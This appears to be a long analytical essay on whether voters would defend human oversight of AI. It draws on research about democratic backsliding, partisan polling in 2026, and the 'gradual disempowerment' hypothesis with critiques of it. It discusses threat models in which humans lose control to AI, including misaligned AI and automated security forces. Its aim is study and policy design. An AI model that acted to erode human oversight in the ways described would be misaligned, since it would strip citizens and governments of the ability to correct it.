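Dutch voters did not remove the parties in charge, but this is poor evidence that they didn't care about the scandal. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and many people trusted Rutte to handle it. Voters who wanted to punish those responsible for the scandal also had no obvious way to do it. The opposition Labour Party had been in government during some of the worst years, and its leader stepped down over the scandal before the election. Pieter Omtzigt, another of the politicians who had exposed it, belonged to one of the governing parties.

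The election is even weaker evidence about whether people would trade control over AI for better service. The affected parents got neither control nor better service, and other voters had never agreed to the algorithm. Many of them probably saw the scandal as being about a harsh law, discrimination and a tax authority that ignored complaints, with the algorithm as only one part. To study that trade, researchers would need a case in which voters knew that a system worked well for most people, knew that officials could no longer correct it, and could vote for a party that promised to restore control in exchange for somewhat slower service.

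The scandal may have had more effect on the people who work with such systems. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) studied how people, including Dutch civil servants soon after the scandal, use advice from algorithms. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of the danger of bias. In many government offices, AI only advises the official who decides, so an official who is willing to question it can protect citizens who will never know that an algorithm was involved.

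## Whether human oversight of AI could become a party issue

Participants in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment read about AI in tax offices and courts without knowing which party had put it there. In an election, they probably would know. If one party came to stand for human control over AI and the other for loosening it, many voters would have to choose between human control and their party. The experiments on undemocratic candidates suggest that most would choose their party.

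American voters don't yet have to choose between their party and human control over AI, because large majorities in both parties want the government to maintain that control. The issue could still become partisan, as climate change did after a period when Republicans and Democrats held similar views on it.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people study carbon taxes or the licensing of AI systems. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people take their views on such subjects from politicians and commentators. When leaders of both parties agree, their supporters mostly accept the shared position, but when the leaders disagree, supporters tend to follow their own side, and the position eventually becomes a sign of party membership. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) notes in its summary of this research that cues from party leaders have the most influence when an issue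 is complex or people know little about it, and both are true of AI.

Party leaders can create a partisan gap over AI oversight even if only a minority of their supporters follow them. Suppose 70% of each party's supporters favour a rule that lets officials shut down dangerous AI systems. Democratic leaders then embrace the rule, Republican leaders attack it, and a quarter of each party's supporters adopt their leaders' position whatever they thought before. Democratic support rises to 77.5% and Republican support falls to 52.5%. If the parties are the same size, overall support falls only to 65%. Most Republican supporters still want the rule, but a Republican senator who votes for it now has to oppose the party's leaders.

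Ma and Miles (2025) tested this mechanism on a less emotional subject, an invented American free trade agreement, and randomly varied which parties supported it. People backed the agreement less when their own party opposed it or the other party favoured it.

### Climate change and the ozone layer

In 1988 Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to use "the White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. As president he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. In 1997 about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

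That December, Bill Clinton's administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which would have bound the United States to cut its emissions. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against the treaty and the science behind it. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. In January 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change should be a top priority for the government.

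Republican leaders changed sides at different times. In 2008 the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, still proposed a cap on emissions. Two years later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who wanted a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one. Inglis had also broken with the party on other subjects, but other Republicans could see the risk of supporting a carbon tax.

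The hole in the ozone layer never divided the parties this way. Ronald Reagan's administration signed a treaty in 1987 to limit the chemicals that caused it, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* cites clear, immediate evidence of the problem as one reason. The treaty was also cheap. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, could sell substitutes for them, whereas coal and oil companies had no comparable replacement for their main product.

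Strict AI rules could cost some large companies a lot of money, which makes AI look more like climate change. But those companies disagree with one another. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that even leaders of companies building the most advanced systems have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

### American opinion in late 2026

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar priority but differed more on how fast AI is developing.

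Other polls that autumn also show how much the party gap depends on the question asked. The table adds figures from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
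|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The government should regulate AI more (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The first and last rows come from the same respondents, who nearly agree about safety but disagree about almost everything to do with Trump. The middle rows come from different polls, so differences of a few points mean little, but Republicans are clearly less worried than Democrats.

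A few years ago, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes a sharper reversal on a second question.

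| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, under Joe Biden | 70% | 54% |
| 2026, under Donald Trump | 61% | 74% |

Both parties' supporters seem to trust the regulator more when their own side runs it, much as Littvay and colleagues' respondents gave a president from their own party more freedom. If these answers mostly express feelings about the president, the gap between the parties could close or reverse again under a Democrat, whereas opinion on climate change didn't reverse when the presidency changed hands. The answers also show that party already affects how people respond to questions about AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which measured American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election, and warned that opinion on AI could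 divide by party as opinion on climate science did.

Beliefs about jobs could make the division last longer. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Some expected AI to replace workers and wanted policies to stop or delay that, while others expected it to help workers and preferred retraining. These views lined up with party loyalties, so a politician could build on an existing divide.

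### Competition with China

Competition with China gives Republicans a reason to oppose AI rules without opposing safety. The argument is that strict rules would leave Americans less safe, because they would slow American companies, Chinese companies wouldn't follow them, and the country that leads in AI will gain military and economic power over the other.

How convincing this argument is depends partly on the rule. Making companies prove that people can shut a system down might delay them by weeks, while a ban on building more powerful systems could delay them by years. A lead is also less valuable to the United States if Americans can't control the systems that provide it.

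People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about a rule. In an invented example, two voters both believe that a rule would cut the chance of a disaster from uncontrolled AI from 5% to 3%, but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20% to 30%. Let D be how bad the disaster would be and C how bad a Chinese lead would be. The rule is worth having if

0.02 × D > 0.10 × C

which means that D must be more than five times C. A voter who thinks the disaster would be ten times as bad as a Chinese lead supports the rule, and one who thinks it would be three times as bad opposes it.

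Support for caution on AI varies with how pollsters describe the risk of falling behind. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. In a later question, reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, pollsters told voters that stricter rules might mean giving up the lead. A majority still wanted the rules, though Republicans were more resistant. However, in a September poll cited in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

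Hearing the economic case against AI rules doesn't necessarily change people's minds. In CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still supported all five of the domestic AI rules in the survey. The argument might persuade more people if it came from a leader they trust.

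### What politicians and companies have done

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans had written the ban, but many Republican senators and governors objected to it. Republican voters also opposed it, by 50% to 31%, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

Trump pursued the same aim in December 2025 by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order clarified where each faction stood. Three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump had also ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke AI", meaning systems the administration considers ideologically biased.

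The "woke AI" order may do more to divide the parties, because it ties AI to an existing argument between them. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Legislators cooperated when they relied on academics rather than partisan groups and kept AI separate from subjects that already divided them. For example, both parties might support a rule about errors in hiring software, but might not if it were presented as a measure against racism. Only about 2% of invited legislators answered the survey, so the case studies are the stronger evidence. Jacobson and colleagues think opportunities for cooperation have since narrowed.

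Campaign spending on AI has mostly discouraged a split along party lines. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, later gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger safeguards. Both groups support candidates from both parties. This could keep AI from becoming a party issue, but it could also leave voters in some districts with no candidate who wants stricter rules.

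Republicans who wanted to follow Trump on AI in the autumn of 2026 would have had trouble, because his message kept changing. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In the survey *Trump and AI*, conducted just after the "hoax" remark, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it.

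The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bears more directly on human control. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, although the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation. Because a Republican administration refused the restrictions, voters could come to see limits on military AI as a Democratic cause. But the dispute is also about whether a company or an elected government should set those limits, and a person who cares about democratic control could reasonably take either side.

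### Divisions within the parties

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants strict rules for AI companies, while many of Trump's donors and advisers want few. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who said that Republican voters generally don't believe that no regulation would be best. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters say they would oppose Republican candidates who put the speed of AI development first. But voters give up nothing by saying this in a poll, and the institute campaigns for tighter rules. The same voters might well stay loyal to the party in an election that also involved immigration and taxes.

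Democrats disagree too. California's Democratic legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in another September poll. A party that clearly supported more human control might gain votes, and people who want that control would have someone to vote for. But the other party might respond by opposing it, which would be a loss for its own supporters who want more control.

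### Would party labels change minds about AI rules?

Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that Democrats had proposed an AI rule and others that Republicans had, then comparing support for it. The closest experiments test parts of this design.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements by an invented politician in late 2024. A pessimistic statement about AI and jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements brought people's views closer together, because each one had more effect on those who had started with the opposite view. The reverse happened with climate change. But the invented politician had no party, so nobody had a reason to reject the message because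 of its source.

Opinions about AI also had little effect on what people did. About 43% of the 11,418 respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but around 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people slightly less willing to sign. Politicians who want to excite their supporters may do better with other issues.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) attached a party label to a chatbot rather than to a rule. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the system was biased against the respondent's party made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. If people come to think of particular AI systems as Republican or Democratic, they may also judge attempts to oversee those systems along party lines.

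### Germany

Germans have several parties to choose from, and the EU sets most of their AI rules. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the centre-right, the centre-left and the Greens. The law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and policing.

Views still differ by party. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the US Democratic Party were more likely than others in their countries to want limits on what AI systems produce, for example to prevent harm or reduce bias. The study interprets this as a sign that people follow their party's leaders, although people who already want such limits may be drawn to these parties.

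Green leaders have not always given that cue. In November 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in pressing for lighter rules on the most general AI models, with the support of its Green economics minister, Robert Habeck. A party responsible for the country's industry may hesitate to back rules its supporters would like.

### Whether voters punish their own party for misusing AI

A party that opposes AI rules might still behave well if voters punished it for misusing AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) tested whether voters would punish deceptive uses of AI in campaigning. In its first survey, 68% of Americans said that attacking an opponent with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) violated campaign norms.

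The researchers then told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about one party's candidates using AI deceptively. A comparison group read nothing. Unlike many people in Krishnarajan's study, partisans recognised the violation even when their own party was responsible, but they still liked their party as much as before.

Jungherr and colleagues attribute this to party loyalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because independents didn't lower their ratings of either party, and neither did people who supported the other side. Perhaps a few candidates' tricks are too minor to change what people think of a whole party. Voters might have punished the individual candidate more, but the experiment couldn't show this because it measured only how much people liked the parties, not whom they would vote for.

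People did blame the technology. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about AI deception in campaigns wanted an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. A party could therefore gain from a deceptive video while the public directs much of its anger at AI developers.

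## How far the comparison between backsliding and lost control over AI holds

Hungarians took 16 years to vote out a government that had weakened their democracy, but when they did, officials counted the votes and the prime minister conceded. Anyone who expects society to correct a slow loss of control over AI is counting on something similar. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that it would work.

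### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why governments and markets serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but governments and markets also need people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of demand. A government that treats its population badly enough runs short of tax revenue, or of soldiers and clerks willing to carry out its orders.

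If AI systems take over most of this work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Their votes may then also count for less. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded by taxes on AI companies could likewise find it easier to ignore its citizens. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

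People could lose control over AI even if no AI system seeks power. Firms and governments hand work over to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that hold back fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice they were losing control and stop it. They answer that trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If the state instead taxes those companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. People might therefore see what is happening but lack the means to change it. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

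*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Hungarians had lost a good deal of influence by 2022 but kept the means of restoring it, so they did not meet this definition.

### The argument from voters

The research on democratic backsliding can be turned into an argument for the same pessimism:

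1. People give up procedural goods, such as independent courts or the power to overrule a decision, for outcomes they value.
2. AI will offer outcomes they value in return for control.
3. The loss of control will come in small steps.
4. So people will not stop it.

Voters do give up democratic procedures, but usually by choosing a candidate whose party and policies they want. Most people reject the same undemocratic proposals when surveyed about them separately. Control over AI is not yet tied to party and policies in this way. The closest evidence is a British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which 81.6% of those who read about a government that had become dependent on AI rated their sense of lost control above the midpoint of the scale. They disliked the loss, but the experiment did not test what they would give up to avoid it.

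AI will probably offer attractive outcomes. Even Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. The weak point of the second premise is that it assumes an exchange, when the people who get the benefits often won't be the ones who decide. For example, an insurer might let AI settle its claims to keep up with a competitor, without its customers having agreed to it.

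Handing over decisions doesn't always mean giving up control, either. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could get more of what they want from AI systems that serve them well than from selfish or incompetent human officials. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control in any worrying sense. But the patient can change doctors, which is the part of control that matters most if the advice gets worse.

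Small steps could make correction easier or harder. Davidson thinks they make it easier, because people can watch the problem develop, understand it better than they do today and use AI to help solve it. That works only if people still have the means to correct the problem after each step. Suppose a benefits agency has 100 experienced caseworkers when it introduces an AI system, and needs 40 to check the system and train new staff. Each year 15% of the remaining caseworkers leave, and the agency doesn't replace them. After four years it still has enough, with 52, but after six years it has only 38, and after eight it has 27.

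Suppose elections fall in the fourth and eighth years. If a scandal breaks in the third year, a party can win the next election on a promise to restore human control, and keep the promise. If it breaks in the fifth, an equally alert public has to wait until the eighth to vote, and by then too few people understand the work for a party to keep that promise.

The third premise would be more worrying if people also got used to each step. In Switzerland, people at first became less accepting of AI. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 adults in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, after it. Across seven kinds of decision that AI might help make, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans alone to decide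 rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell clearly in four of the seven cases. This is good evidence that people don't automatically accept a technology as it spreads. But 17 months is a short time, and most respondents probably didn't yet rely on AI for anything important.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Hungarians put up with one step of backsliding after another and still voted the government out. The argument also needs the premise that by the time enough people object, they can no longer undo what has happened. Experiments on voters can't establish this, because it depends on institutions and technology as well as opinion. Kulveit and colleagues try to establish it, and much of the criticism of their work is about whether they succeed.

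### Criticism of the hypothesis and replies

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really cases of either misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people don't want, or power ending up with a small group of humans. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if AI systems did what they were told. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people, who are few enough to reach an agreement. In rough notes, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

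Kulveit replied that AI systems inside an institution would serve the institution and not the person nominally in charge. British tax collectors still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today he has almost no control over either. Another reader made the fair objection that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was overthrown.

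The aristocracy is a better example of a quiet loss. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast that English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Noticing the change did not give them control over it. Few people now regret their decline, and in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful decline in human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. But the outcome could be worse for humanity as a whole, because aristocrats who lost their privileges could still work for a living and live under laws that humans made for humans, and people who had lost power to AI might have neither protection.

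If Davidson is right about concentration of power, most voters would still lose their influence. But the comparison with backsliding would be closer, because voters would again have identifiable people to blame and, for a while, to vote against.

Davidson also describes how an agreement between powerful actors could fail. Two countries might both want to slow down, but each would first need its own AI to inspect the other's for hidden instructions. Neither would let in a foreign system that might leak its secrets, so neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement. This seems plausible between rival states, but less so within one country, where a government can order companies to open their systems to inspection.

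Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that in scenarios like Kulveit's, reactions make the problem worse and almost none slow it down. Jedlička expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did more recently when they struck for rules on AI. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly and assume that AI-run security forces could suppress it. Jedlička thinks a major conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced is more likely than a smooth decline.

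The biggest gap in the original paper is probably its treatment of resistance. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to keep human influence may end up weaker than those that don't. Their case therefore depends heavily on how much growth a country loses by keeping people in charge. If the loss is small, a country can accept it whatever its rivals choose.

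### Reasons to worry less than about backsliding

Voters who want to keep human control over AI don't yet have to abandon their party to do so, unlike most voters who want to punish an undemocratic candidate from their own party.

People also start out suspicious of AI, as the Swiss and American surveys show. Elected leaders who weakened democracy usually began with the trust of the voters who had just chosen them. An AI system that takes over welfare decisions has no such supporters, and its first serious mistake may confirm what people already feared. But suspicion is a crude safeguard, because it can block useful systems that officials could easily correct along with dangerous ones they couldn't.

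People also have less reason to make excuses for an AI system than for their own party. When Graham and Svolik extended their model to allow for a partisan double standard, they estimated a 48.4% bias towards voters' own party, and concluded that Americans are neither fully principled nor purely instrumental about democracy. Few people feel that kind of loyalty to a tax office's software. That could change, because a minister who introduced the software has a reputation to protect, and so do the minister's supporters. Jedlička also expects some people to become attached to AI systems that care for them or keep them company, and they may take criticism of AI personally.

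### Reasons to worry more

In South Korea, everyone knew who had declared martial law. In Kulveit's scenario, hundreds of agencies and thousands of companies each make a defensible decision, and no single decision takes control away from the public. A voter who is angry about the result has no one to vote against. Opposition politicians and journalists would also find it hard to build a campaign around it, since each official can truthfully say that their own system works well.

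The benefits of AI are also more immediate than those of most policies. A voter who backs an undemocratic candidate for a tax cut may wait years for it or never get it. Someone whose welfare claim takes three days with AI instead of six weeks notices at once, and would also notice if a new government brought back the old procedure. A party that promised to restore human control might therefore have to ask voters to accept longer waits.

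Individuals may not really be able to refuse AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users can lose influence over their own beliefs and actions, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. An accountant who dislikes AI may have to use it because competing accountants do. The number of people who use AI is therefore weak evidence of how many would have voted for an economy that requires it.

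Many decisions to hand control to AI never reach voters. Backsliding leaders usually need a majority in parliament, which gives the opposition a bill and a date to organise around, but a hospital can buy a diagnostic system through ordinary procurement without such a vote. Kulveit and colleagues recommend that governments require human oversight of important decisions, though they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a rule if it costs them more money.

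The most serious difference is that losing control over AI may also remove the means of regaining it. After Hungary's election, the new government could give orders to the same police, tax officials and teachers, and replace the people at the top. A government elected to take back control from AI might find no people able to do the work. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a government also loses bargaining power once AI has replaced its experts, because it can't credibly threaten to end a contract with the only supplier able to run its services. Poland's presidential vetoes show how much trouble a new government can have even when the obstacle is one person with a fixed term.

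Handing government work to AI does not have to be permanent. A country can train caseworkers again, as it can rebuild an army, if it accepts several years of poor service. For most public services, reversing the change is likely to be slow and expensive for a long time before it becomes impossible. Automating military and security systems is more dangerous, because automated systems may not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers can.

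### Voting when both parties offer weak oversight

Suppose voters do notice the problem and want to use an election to correct it. Graham and Svolik's model has an awkward implication for them. Let M be how weak a party's oversight of AI is, from 0 for strong to 1 for weak, and let δ be how much a voter cares about it. A voter who prefers Party 1's other policies by an amount G stays with Party 1 only if

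G > δ(M₁ − M₂)

If both parties offer weak oversight, M₁ and M₂ are both 1 and the right-hand side is zero. The voter then chooses based on issues such as taxes or immigration, however large δ is. Even if the parties are so similar that the voter loses almost nothing by switching, switching does not strengthen oversight.

The next table uses the evenly spread electorate from the earlier example, with the parties at −0.25 and 0.25 and δ at 0.2. Party 1 is on the right.

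| Oversight offered | Party 1's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Both parties weak | 50% |
| Party 1 weak, Party 2 strong | 40% |
| The same, but Party 1's supporters now care a quarter as much | 47.5% |

A division between the parties can lead both to offer stronger oversight. Party 2 can win ten points from its rival by offering it, which gives Party 1 a good reason to match the offer, even if its leaders don't care about oversight. Graham and Svolik call democracy "self-enforcing" when politicians expect enough of their own supporters to punish them for breaking its rules, and oversight of AI could work the same way.

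The last row shows the downside. If Party 1's leaders attack oversight instead of matching the offer, some of their supporters will adopt the leaders' view. In this example the loss shrinks to 2.5 points, which Party 1 may decide to accept. It can then win the election on the economy and weaken oversight with voters' apparent approval. Oversight might also change with every change of government, which would make it hard for agencies to keep trained staff.

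Voters would be better off if both parties agreed to support strong oversight, but voters couldn't enforce the agreement. If both parties dropped oversight after the same lobbying campaign, voters would have no rival party to switch to. A referendum avoids this problem because people can vote on oversight without changing their party, as some Missouri Republicans seem to have done with their state's electoral map. A primary also allows this if a candidate takes up the issue. Both work only while officials can still carry out what voters decide.

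### An experiment that would test the comparison

To test whether people treat lost control over AI like an attack on democracy, researchers could put both in the same candidate-choice experiment. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* provides part of a design. Its respondents compared nine pairs of invented AI rules, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first and whether government authorities or technology firms would be in charge. In the new experiment, respondents would instead compare candidates for governor who want to change how the state handles welfare benefit appeals.

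| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Candidate's party | The respondent's own, the other one, or not shown |
| Who would decide appeals | Independent judges, as now; an AI system; a panel loyal to the governor |
| Benefit of a change | None, or a decision in three days instead of six weeks |
| Reversing the change | Possible within a month, possible only after about five years, or practically impossible |
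| Opponent's plan | Keep the judges, or make the same change |

The loyal panel is an ordinary attack on the independence of the courts, and the AI system is a loss of human control. The two plans would otherwise be the same, including the faster decisions. If respondents punish candidates about equally for either plan, and sharing the respondent's party protects those candidates to about the same degree, the research on backsliding is a good guide to AI. If the AI plan loses candidates far more votes, even among respondents from their own party, public suspicion of AI is a stronger defence than the argument from voters implies.

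The design should separate how easily people can stop using an AI system from how independently it makes decisions. Baumann and colleagues distinguished four levels of human control, from decisions by humans alone to decisions by AI alone. But a system that decides alone may be easy to switch off next month, while one that only advises officials may be impossible to replace because they can no longer work without it. People who object to the first and accept the second would keep humans making the decisions but could lose the ability to remove the AI, which matters more.

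Before choosing a candidate, respondents would rate how much control citizens would keep under each plan, to show whether they recognised any loss. They would also need a way to object when both candidates support the same plan, such as not voting or voting on the plan in a separate referendum. If many rejected a plan that both candidates supported, their opposition would not have shown up in a choice between the candidates alone.

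Researchers would need roughly 12,500 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that a candidate's party halves a 10-point penalty. That means 1,250 people making ten choices each, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. They would need about four times as many choices to test whether a faster decision changes this effect of party by 5 points.

A single survey can't test the premise about small steps, so some respondents should return every few weeks. One group would vote on the complete and practically irreversible AI plan at once. Another would vote on it in five stages, each offering a small improvement in service and starting from what the previous stage left in place. If the second group ends up with a plan that the first group rejects, small steps do weaken resistance. At every stage, half of the second group could also see an estimate of how long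 it would take to undo the changes so far. If this makes them stop earlier, governments could help voters by publishing the same estimate for real systems.
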